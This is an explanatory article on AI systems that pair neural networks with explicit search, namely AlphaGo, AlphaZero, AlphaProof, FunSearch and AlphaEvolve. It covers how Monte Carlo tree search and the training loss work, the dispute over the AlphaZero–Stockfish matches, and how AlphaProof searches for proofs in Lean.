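# AlphaGo, AlphaProof, AlphaEvolve and the limits of the deep learning paradigm: systems that combine learned networks with explicit search

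## What are search-plus-learning systems, and why are they hard to classify?

A search-plus-learning system combines a trained neural network with a search procedure that engineers wrote. The network supplies estimates that nobody could easily write down as rules, such as which moves in a board game look promising or which step might come next in a proof. The search procedure uses these estimates to explore possibilities, and a conventional program, such as one that applies the rules of the game or checks proofs, checks which of them succeed. The AI laboratory Google DeepMind built the best-known examples. Its AlphaGo system beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and its later systems play chess, prove theorems in formal mathematics and write new algorithms.

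People on both sides of the debate over whether the methods behind today's AI will produce general agents cite AlphaGo and its successors. A general agent is a single system that could act competently across a very wide range of tasks. How much AlphaGo and its successors bear on the debate depends on what kind of systems they are, and that question has no settled answer.

### Neural networks and the deep learning paradigm

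A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. The first layer receives numbers that encode a board position, a picture or a piece of text. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, combines the results and passes them to the next layer, and the last layer gives the output. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is useless.

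Gradient descent is the standard way to improve a network's weights. Engineers define a loss L, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. For each weight, a computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes and η is a small step size. Training repeats this step many times on fresh examples.

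*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the first stage of AlphaGo's training. A 13-layer network learned to predict expert human moves from 30 million positions from an online Go server, each paired with the move the expert chose. It learned from these examples, without hand-written rules about what makes a move good. Given only the board and the preceding moves, the trained network predicted the expert's choice in 55.7% of the positions held back for testing.

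A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from text in much the same way. It is trained to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, over an enormous body of writing. A network that does this well enough can continue a prompt with an answer, an explanation or working computer code.

Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, date its arrival to 2012, when a network called AlexNet made a breakthrough in an image-recognition contest. Deep learning displaced symbolic AI, in which people write explicit facts and rules and a program draws conclusions from them. According to Hsu (2020), in *AI and Play, Part 2*, a human programmer supplies the rules in symbolic AI, whereas a machine learning program derives them from data.

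"The deep learning paradigm" is a looser term. It can simply mean the technique, but in arguments about limits it usually means something closer to the claim that neural networks, with more data and computing power, will reach human-level intelligence without much else. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough for that. The vast majority said no, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, and most thought a heavy dose of symbolic AI would be necessary. The answer depends on what "alone" means, and it is unclear from the question whether a Go program that combines a 13-layer network with tree search would fall inside the paradigm.

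### Search, and the programs that supply its facts

Explicit search is a programmed procedure that generates candidate moves, proofs or programs, scores them and selects which to pursue. It doesn't require a neural network. A car's navigation system, for example, plans a route by extending possible routes road by road, adding up the travel time and dropping those that are already slower than an alternative.

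Plain search fails when the space is large enough. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues estimate that a game has about b^d possible move sequences, where b is the number of legal moves in a position and d is the length of the game. Chess, with b around 35 and d around 80, has roughly 10^123 sequences. Go, with b around 250 and d around 150, has roughly 10^360. A trained network can reduce both the breadth and the depth of the search. Its policy gives a probability for each move, which lets the search ignore most of the branches at each position. Its value estimates the final result, which lets the search stop long before the game would end.

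Search also depends on information from other programs. A simulator computes exactly what follows from each action. A solitaire game on a phone contains a simulator that returns the new layout of the cards after each legal move. A verifier accepts or rejects a finished answer, as a sudoku app does when the player fills in the last square. An evaluator gives a candidate solution a numerical score, as a typing tutor does when it rates an attempt in words per minute. Scores make it possible to rank two imperfect attempts, which a verdict of "accept" or "reject" does not.

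The same software may fill more than one of these roles. The programmed rules of Go determine both the position after each move and the winner at the end. Lean, a proof assistant in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check, also fills two roles. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Lean executes each proof step and returns the goals that remain, which makes it a simulator. Lean's kernel, a small core program, then checks the completed proof, which makes Lean a verifier as well.

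An end-to-end learned agent chooses its actions using only its trained network, with no programmed search around it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes one built for comparison in tests of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo. That player ran its network once per move and played whichever move the network rated most probable.

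### Five systems side by side

AlphaGo and its descendant AlphaZero use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations and visits moves that look promising more often. AlphaZero learns entirely from self-play (games against itself). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaProof applies the design to mathematics, with proof steps in place of moves. Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July of that year, more than a year before publishing the full method.

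FunSearch and AlphaEvolve run an evolutionary loop instead of a tree search. The loop keeps a population of programs, prompts an LLM for variations on the better ones, scores the results and uses the high-scoring programs to seed the next round. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presented its successor, which works on much longer programs.

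| System | Year | Learned part | Engineered search | Source of truth | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 2016 | Policy and value networks, trained on human games and self-play | Monte Carlo tree search | Rules of Go | A move |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | One network per game with policy and value outputs, trained on self-play only | Monte Carlo tree search | Rules of Go, chess or shogi | A move |
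| FunSearch | 2023 | A pretrained LLM with fixed weights | Evolutionary loop over short programs | Scoring program | A function of some 10–20 lines |
| AlphaProof | Announced 2024, published 2025 | A 3-billion-parameter network that proposes proof steps and estimates difficulty | Tree search over proof steps | Lean proof checker | A formal proof or disproof |
| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | Pretrained Gemini LLMs | Evolutionary loop over whole code files | Scoring program | A program of up to hundreds of lines |

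In every row, the source of truth is conventional code that training does not change. The learned parts differ more. Each AlphaZero network starts from random weights and learns one board game, whereas the Gemini models in AlphaEvolve were already general-purpose language models before they were used in an evolutionary loop. AlphaProof's network is in between. It is first trained, like a language model, to predict the next token on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then specialises in Lean.

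The systems also differ in how much human work they leave to the user. Everyone who trains a chess program uses the same rules of chess, but an AlphaEvolve user has to specify each new problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with the system, the user also supplies a description of the problem in ordinary language and a starting program, usually a naive one. So part of AlphaEvolve's success on a given problem may come from the user rather than from the network or Google DeepMind's engineers.

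### Three places where search can sit

Systems that use search differ in what remains after the search ends. The search can run while the network trains, when the system is used, or in an outer loop around a network that never changes.

The original AlphaGo, in the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, used tree search to choose moves but not to train its networks. Its policy network learned from human games and then from games it played without tree search, and its value network learned to predict the winners of such games. The engineers combined the networks with MCTS only after this training, so the search had no influence on the weights. Switching the search off leaves exactly the networks that training produced, and the drop in playing strength measures everything the search contributed.

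AlphaZero, like AlphaGo Zero before it, also searches during training. A network and a search algorithm play games together, the network learns to predict the resulting moves and winners, and the improved network is used in the next round of search (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). Because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, the network can improve by copying them. This is a form of distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the output of a stronger or slower process. Switching off AlphaZero's search during play therefore does not remove the effects of search, since the weights already contain much of what earlier searches found. If the network plays well without search, that could be evidence of what networks can do by themselves, or of how well search trained it.

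FunSearch is the clearest case of an outer loop. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a Google language model for code, and kept it frozen throughout. Progress during a run accumulates in a database of programs, from which the system draws examples for the next prompt. The discovery is ordinary code that runs without the language model or the evolutionary loop. Everything the search achieved is in that code, which a mathematician can read, and no trained agent has gained a new skill. AlphaEvolve has the same structure. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which builds on an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, places the whole discovery process at inference time, with no training on the target problem.

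The three places can overlap. AlphaProof searches during training and again when it faces a new problem. For the hardest problems, it also trains during use, on variants of the problem it has to solve.

AlphaEvolve raises a different complication because it can involve two levels of search. In what Georgiev and colleagues call its search mode, it evolves programs that are themselves search procedures, each with a fixed time budget (for example, 100 seconds) to find the best mathematical object it can. Engineers wrote the outer search, but a language model wrote the inner one, so a definition based on "a search procedure written by engineers" covers only the outer search.

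### The problem of classification

Writers who agree on these facts still classify the systems in opposite ways. Hsu presents AlphaGo's victory as one of the most influential demonstrations that deep learning is superior to old-fashioned symbolic AI, while acknowledging that the program still uses a form of tree search. Scientific American describes AlphaGo as an example of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. In this view, the tree of possible moves is the symbolic part, and the network makes it small enough to search.

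The developers' descriptions do not settle how to classify these systems. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues conclude in favour of "a pure reinforcement learning approach", although the program runs a tree search before every move. By "pure" they mean that it uses no human game records. Two accurate descriptions of AlphaEvolve emphasise different parts of the system: Google DeepMind calls it a coding agent powered by language models, while Georgiev and colleagues call it, at its core, "a sophisticated search algorithm".

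The boundary between deep learning and neurosymbolic AI is also unclear. Scientific American calls the definition of neurosymbolic AI blurry, and its examples include a language model that writes Python code, runs it and reports the answer. By that standard, a chatbot with access to a calculator might qualify. A definition of deep learning that ruled out any procedure written by engineers would be too strict, because it would exclude networks trained with gradient descent, which almost everyone would count as deep learning.

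The word "general" is also ambiguous. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero a general-purpose algorithm, but they trained a separate instance for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. AlphaZero's training method is general, whereas a general agent in most forecasts means one trained system with many abilities.

Anyone who claims that deep learning will not produce general agents therefore needs to say whether these systems count as deep learning. If AlphaZero and AlphaProof count, the claim has to be consistent with what they can do, and it also covers any future agent built the same way. If they do not count, the claim is only about networks on their own. It could then be true even if a network combined with a modest amount of engineered search became a general agent, which the sceptic probably did not mean to allow.

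An optimist who points to AlphaGo as proof of how far deep learning can go also has to decide whether tree search is part of deep learning. If it is, the paradigm includes hand-written procedures and, in these five cases, an exact source of truth. If search is a separate ingredient, AlphaGo's record is evidence about the combination, and the optimist has to say how much of that record is due to the network.

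## How does AlphaZero combine a network with tree search?

AlphaZero searches by running simulations, each of which adds one position to the tree and evaluates it once with the network. In the first AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues used 800 simulations per move during training, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess.

The network takes an encoding of the board and returns a policy, p, and a value, v. The value ranges from −1 to 1, where −1 is a loss for the player whose turn it is, 0 is a draw and 1 is a win.

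### One move, step by step

The program stores three numbers for every move in the tree. N is the number of simulations that passed through the move. Q is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. P is the probability the policy assigned to the move before the search tried it.

Each simulation starts with selection. From the current position, the program calculates a total for every legal move and follows the move with the highest total:

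Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Here ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant that the engineers set to control how much the search explores. Q is high for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is large when the network rates a move highly (high P) and the search has rarely tried it (low N). Because ΣN increases with every simulation, the bonus for a neglected move slowly rises. If P is very low, though, the search may not try the move for a long time, so a poor policy can make the search miss a good move.

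The program applies the same rule at each position until it follows a move that no simulation has tried. The simulator then computes the position after this move, and the program adds it to the tree. The network evaluates the new position. Its probabilities become the P values of the moves available there, and its v is the estimate for the whole line of play. If the game has ended, the rules give the true result instead.

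In the last step of a simulation, called backup, the program passes v back along the path to the current position. For every move on the path, it adds 1 to N and recalculates Q as the average of all the values passed back through that move so far. The sign of v flips from one move to the next, since a good position for one player is equally bad for the opponent.

Suppose that c is 1.5 and the player has three moves, which have had 15 visits between them:

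| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| C | −0.10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The square root of 15 is about 3.87, so B's bonus is 1.5 × 0.3 × 3.87 / 5, or about 0.35. B has the highest total, so the next simulation follows it, even though the policy gave A twice the probability. If this simulation goes badly and returns −0.30, B's average over five visits falls to 0.10 and its total to 0.40. A's total rises slightly, to 0.43, because ΣN is now 16, so the search returns to A.

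After the last simulation in a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. The visit count is more reliable than Q, because a single mistaken evaluation can give a high Q to a move with only one or two visits. A move gets hundreds of visits only if its Q stays high as the search looks deeper, or if the policy rated it very highly from the start.

MCTS averages position evaluations, whereas alpha-beta search, the usual method in chess programs, assumes that each side always picks the best reply. In alpha-beta search, one badly misjudged position can therefore determine the score of a whole line. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits neural networks because their errors tend to cancel out over a large part of the tree.

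### How the search trains the network

During self-play, AlphaZero also uses the visit counts as training data. For each position it records a search policy, π, which gives move a the probability

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the legal moves b. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly π favours the most visited move. When τ is 1, each move's probability is simply its share of the visits. As τ approaches 0, the most visited move receives all the probability.

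If the search in the example ended after 800 visits, with 200 for A, 580 for B and 20 for C, then π at a temperature of 1 would be 0.25, 0.725 and 0.025. The network's own policy was 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The network can learn from the difference between the two lists. When the game ends, the program adds the result, z, to the record of every position in the game.

Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

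(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value. If the network's estimate was 0.1 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. The middle term measures how far the network's policy p is from the search policy π. In the example it is about 1.06, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.67 if p matched π exactly. The last term is a small penalty on large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games. Its constant c is unrelated to the c in the selection rule.

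As the policy moves closer to the search's choices, the next search improves too, because it starts with better move probabilities and uses fewer simulations on bad moves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as planning and learning improving each other. Training also uses the results of finished games, which are determined by the rules, so the network doesn't learn only from its own estimates.

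However, the search yields a better policy only if the value estimates in the tree are accurate enough, as Trudeau and Bowling (2023) point out in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*. AlphaZero needs varied games to learn accurate values, so it adds random noise to the P values of the moves available in the current position and sometimes plays moves other than the most visited one. But too much randomness makes it learn from weak play. Each full game also gives it only one result to learn values from. Trudeau and Bowling started many self-play games from stored positions instead of the opening position, and their program learned faster than standard AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go.

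Training may not need a tree search at all. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained a network by looking only one move ahead. Their program tries every legal move, evaluates the resulting positions with the network and uses the best score as the training target. They tested it on Connect Four and on Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Perfect solvers exist for both games at the sizes they used, so they could compare the network's values with the true ones. The simpler method learned more accurate values than their version of AlphaZero, with less computation.

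These games are small, and the results on larger ones are preliminary. The method still needs exact rules to compute the next positions, and Boige and colleagues found that tree search remained useful for turning accurate values into strong moves. Even so, AlphaZero's success does not prove that tree search is the only way to train such a network.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) at University College London independently developed the same loop and called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The "expert" is a slow, strong tree search, and the "apprentice" is a fast network that learns to imitate it and then guides the next search. They published their first version, which had a policy network but no value network, between the submission and publication of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper.

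They tested the two halves of the loop separately on a 9×9 Hex board. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. The network played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. They then used this network to guide the search, and the combination won 97% of its games against the plain version. Running the network made the search half as fast, but extra computing time does not explain the gain, because a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original.

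To test visit counts as a training target, Anthony and colleagues also trained one network to predict the search's chosen move and another to match the full distribution of visits. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the network trained on visits was roughly 50 Elo points stronger. (Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a 200-point lead corresponds to about a 75% chance of winning.) The visit counts probably helped because they show how close the alternatives were. Training on them penalizes the network only slightly for confusing two nearly equal moves, but heavily for preferring a bad move to a good one.

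The final program beat MoHex 1.0 in 75.3% of games when both ran 10,000 simulations. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. Anthony and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as their program did, so DeepMind's contribution was partly to show how much the loop could achieve with more computation.

### What DeepMind removed and what it kept

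AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui, relied on human knowledge beyond the human games it learned from. Its inputs included hand-designed features of the position. It evaluated positions by combining the value network with rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end. A small, fast policy, also trained on human moves, chose the moves in these rollouts.

AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol five months later, kept this design but used larger networks. Its value network learned from fast games played by the whole program, including its search, rather than by the policy network alone. Search therefore influenced the weights before AlphaGo Zero, but only those of the value network.

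DeepMind made its largest simplification in AlphaGo Zero, removing the human games, the hand-made features and the rollouts, and replacing the separate policy and value networks with one network that outputs both a policy and a value. AlphaZero then stopped using symmetry. A Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its meaning, so AlphaGo Zero got eight training positions from each one it played. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forward and castling differs on the two sides of the board.

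| Component | AlphaGo Fan | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hand-made input features | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rollouts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Board symmetries | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search during training | No | For the value network | Yes | Yes |
| Exact rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grid-shaped board encoding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
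| Monte Carlo tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AlphaGo Zero used a new network for self-play only after it won more than 55% of its games in a 400-game trial against the previous best network. AlphaZero dropped this trial and always uses its latest weights. It also uses almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go.

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues compared self-play with learning from human games by training a second network of the same design to imitate human players. This network predicted 54.3% of professional moves, against 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, because it used AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm but started from human games and kept the hand-made features and the rollouts. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. We can't tell from the score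 which of these three differences held Master back, but AlphaGo Zero clearly did not need human games, hand-made features or rollouts.

Silver and Hassabis credit AlphaGo Zero's strength above all to the new training algorithm, but the network's design also mattered a great deal. In a test that held the training games fixed, performance improved by more than 600 Elo points after a switch to a residual network, a design from image recognition in which each block adds its output to its input. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero therefore benefited from better network engineering, even though it contained less human knowledge of Go than its predecessors.

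Engineers still supplied AlphaZero with the rules, the board encoding and the search. The network receives the board as a stack of grids, one for each type of piece. In chess, further grids record castling rights and repeated positions. Engineers also set a maximum game length and adjusted the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves.

DeepMind lists most of these items as domain knowledge that AlphaZero uses, but leaves out MCTS, which it regards as a general-purpose method. That is reasonable, since AlphaZero uses the same search for all three games. But people designed that search, and the AlphaGo Zero paper notes that researchers originally introduced it for Go. "No human knowledge" is accurate only if "knowledge" means knowing how to play a particular game well.

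### Training scale and match results

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million self-play games, with 1,600 simulations per move. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games.

AlphaZero's much shorter training times depended on 5,000 of Google's TPU chips, which generated games in parallel. The 2017 paper reports 9 hours and 44 million games for chess, 12 hours and 24 million games for shogi, and 34 hours and 21 million games for Go. In chess, AlphaZero passed the level of Stockfish, a leading program, after four hours. That is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

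| Match | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (3 days of training) v AlphaGo Lee | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) v AlphaGo Master | 89 | 0 | 11 |
| AlphaZero v Stockfish, chess, 2017 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero v Elmo, shogi, 2017 | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaZero v AlphaGo Zero (3 days), Go, 2017 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| AlphaZero v Stockfish, chess, 2018 | 155 | 839 | 6 |

AlphaGo Zero achieved the 100–0 result with 4 TPUs against AlphaGo Lee's 48. DeepMind presents the 60–40 result in Go as evidence that a general method can do without board symmetries, but AlphaZero made up for the missing symmetries at least partly with more data. It had trained on about four times as many games as its opponent, and each training step used twice as many positions.

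### The dispute over Stockfish

The 2017 chess match drew immediate criticism. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with one minute per move and a 1-gigabyte hash table, the memory in which a chess program stores positions it has already analysed. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the results "not particularly meaningful" in a statement that Pineta reposted on the Lichess forum (*Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*). He said that the developers had put a lot of work into making Stockfish spend extra time at critical moments, and that a fixed minute per move made this work useless. The version was also a year old, and nobody had tested it much with so many threads. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) carried the same complaint about the time limit, noting that most competitions give each player a fixed amount of time for the whole game.

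The memory setting was more contentious. In *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, one contributor calculated that Stockfish, searching 70 million positions per second, would overwrite the whole table about once a second, and suggested 32 or 64 gigabytes instead. Another asked whether anyone had measured a benefit from a larger table, and how much AlphaZero would gain from an opening book (a stored library of good first moves) and from control over its own time.

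For the peer-reviewed paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018), DeepMind ran a new match between AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores and, according to chess24, used the same configuration as in the Top Chess Engine Championship, a leading computer chess tournament. Of the 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. The results in shogi and Go barely changed: AlphaZero won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

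The critics were right that the first match was a poor measure of the gap between AlphaZero and Stockfish, but fairer conditions did not reverse the result. With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% in 2017 and about 57% in 2018, which correspond to leads of roughly 100 and 50 Elo points. Stockfish's settings may not explain the whole decline, since the time limits also changed for both programs.

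Whatever settings are chosen, AlphaZero and Stockfish are hard to compare because they ran on different hardware. AlphaZero used four TPUs, which Stockfish could not have used, and there is no agreed way to equate TPUs with ordinary processors. The number of positions searched can be compared directly, and AlphaZero searched about 60,000 per second while Stockfish searched about 60 million. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it was searching roughly one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. AlphaZero used far more computation on each position, because it ran a deep network where Stockfish applied a quick hand-made formula.

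## How does AlphaProof search for formal proofs?

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's combination of a network and tree search to proofs in Lean. Every Lean proof begins with a list of assumptions and a goal, which is the statement to prove. The user changes the goal by entering a tactic, a command that carries out a step of reasoning.

### A proof as a game with an exact referee

Suppose we know that two statements, P and Q, are both true, and we want to prove "Q and P". A complete Lean proof looks like this:

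```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

In the first line, h names the assumption that P and Q both hold (∧ means "and"), and Q ∧ P is the goal. The tactic `constructor` replaces this goal with two smaller ones, Q and P. `exact h.2` proves Q using the second half of h, so only P remains. The last line proves P in the same way, which leaves no goals and completes the proof. If the user had tried `exact h.1` on the goal Q, Lean would have returned an error and left the goal unchanged, because h.1 is a proof of P.

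Proving a theorem in Lean resembles playing a game. The position is the current list of goals and assumptions, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals remain. Lean works out the result of each move, and its kernel checks the finished proof and rejects arguments that are plausible but mistaken. Proofs in ordinary language have no equally reliable automatic check. Hubert and colleagues point out that researchers who train language models on such proofs have to compare final answers with known solutions or use graders that make mistakes.

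The kernel is software, so it can contain bugs. The release notes of Lean (2026) describe one, fixed in July 2026, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement as a theorem. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug came to light after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report.

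### From one million problems to 80 million

A theorem prover needs many statements to train on, whereas AlphaZero can generate any number of training games from a single opening position. People had written relatively few such statements in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean.

Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, and for about 50 of them they also wrote out the reasoning behind the translation. Gemini used this reasoning as a pattern to produce reasoning for the rest, which gave about 7,000 training examples. The model then practised translating problems that already had a correct translation. A fast version of AlphaProof tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the known one, and every success became another example, which increased the total to about 70,000.

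The finished translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems on its first attempt. It did much better in algebra (81.3%) than in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement (33.3%). It produced several versions of each problem, turning about a million problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements. Many were poor translations, but AlphaProof can still practice on them because each is a precise statement that it can try to prove or disprove.

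The translation work took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof then spent learning to prove the statements. A TPU-day is one chip running for a day.

### What the network learns

AlphaProof's network takes Lean's text display of the current goals and assumptions as input, and outputs tactics as text. Its value output estimates how many steps the proof still needs. After general training on code and mathematical text, the network learned from about 300,000 steps of human proofs in Mathlib, the Lean community's library of formal mathematics.

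The main stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which AlphaProof improves through trial and error. A central program called the matchmaker picks a statement and randomly assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. In the settings that Hubert and colleagues published, a new statement gets 250 search simulations, and this budget increases by 17% with each recent failure, up to 16,000. The matchmaker favours new statements and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, and it rarely returns to statements that AlphaProof has mastered. Self-play automatically gives AlphaZero an opponent of its own strength, but AlphaProof needs the matchmaker to choose problems of suitable difficulty.

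When a search succeeds, the network learns to predict the tactics in the completed proof. It learns nothing from failed searches, whereas AlphaZero's network learns from both won and lost games.

AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic it applies, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, only the longest branch counts. For example, if two subgoals need three and five more tactics, the score from that point is −5 rather than −8. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule partly because it encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

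A short Lean proof may involve a great deal of computation. Problem 2 of the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks for a proof that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is less than 1, for positive numbers in decreasing order that add up to 1. AlphaProof's proof has two tactics. The first applies a standard inequality between geometric and arithmetic means from Mathlib. The second calls `nlinarith`, a program that searches for proofs of inequalities, and gives it a few useful facts. AlphaProof found the right theorem and the right facts, but people wrote both the theorem and `nlinarith`, so Lean's contributors deserve part of the credit for this proof.

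### Searching when one step leaves several goals

AlphaProof chooses which branch to explore with nearly the same formula as AlphaZero, but Q depends on T, the estimated number of tactics needed to finish the proof:

Q = 0.99^(T − 1)

A move that should finish the proof immediately has a Q of 1. Q falls to about 0.91 if ten tactics remain and to about 0.61 if fifty remain.

A Lean tactic can contain any formula, so AlphaProof can't list every possible tactic the way a chess program lists every legal move. Its network proposes six tactics at a time. Lean runs them, and the search discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same position. If the search keeps returning to a position, the network proposes six more. With the published settings, this first happens after about 2,150 visits. Under the same settings, the exploration bonus depends very little on the probability the network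 assigned to each tactic, so the network's policy influences the search mainly through the tactics it proposes, and much less through their ranking.

Some tactics split a goal into several, and AlphaProof then has to prove all of them. The search tree therefore contains AND nodes, where every branch must succeed, as well as OR nodes, where AlphaProof chooses between tactics and only one has to succeed. At an AND node, the search prioritizes the unproved goal that looks hardest. This makes sense because if that goal turns out to be impossible, any time spent on the easier ones is wasted.

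AND nodes have a rough equivalent in chess, where a winning plan has to work against every reply. But AlphaProof has no opponent, so values don't change sign from one step to the next. AlphaZero plays a move and then searches from the new position, whereas AlphaProof keeps one tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier position. A bad early tactic therefore wastes time but doesn't by itself make the attempt fail.

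The search stops when it finds a proof or disproof, or runs out of simulations. The standard Lean program then rechecks any proof or disproof it found from a separate file, and another check confirms that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

### Training on variants of one problem

When a long search fails, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, training on variants of the problem and repeatedly retrying the original.

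Gemini writes most of the variants. Its prompts include examples from 791 problem-variant pairs that illustrate ways mathematicians approach a difficult problem. Gemini might simplify the problem, generalise it, break it into parts or suggest an intermediate result. Another program makes systematic changes to the assumptions and the goal. Promising variants become the starting point for more, over as many as 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands for each problem. AlphaProof then repeats its main training loop on this collection, starting from the fully trained network, until it proves the original problem.

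Before DeepMind published the details, Rute (2024) suggested in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem* why this might work. Independent attempts at a proof share no information, and different paths in a search tree share only the steps before they separate. When AlphaProof trains on a successful proof, it updates the network's weights, so every later search can use what the network learned.

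*AlphaProof and the IMO* describes the weight changes as applying only to the problem at hand. In the benchmark tests, however, Hubert and colleagues trained on variants of many test problems at the same time, so a proof of one problem's variant could have helped with another problem.

### Solve rates

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had translated into Lean. MiniF2F consists mainly of high-school competition problems. Formal-imo contains 258 past IMO problems in algebra, number theory and combinatorics. The Putnam set has 189 problems from an undergraduate competition.

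| Method | Average computation per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

With only two minutes of search, AlphaProof solved far more of the Putnam set than earlier provers had. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a leading system from 2025, solved 5.3%. Extending AlphaProof's search from two minutes to 12 hours added about ten percentage points on each of the two harder sets.

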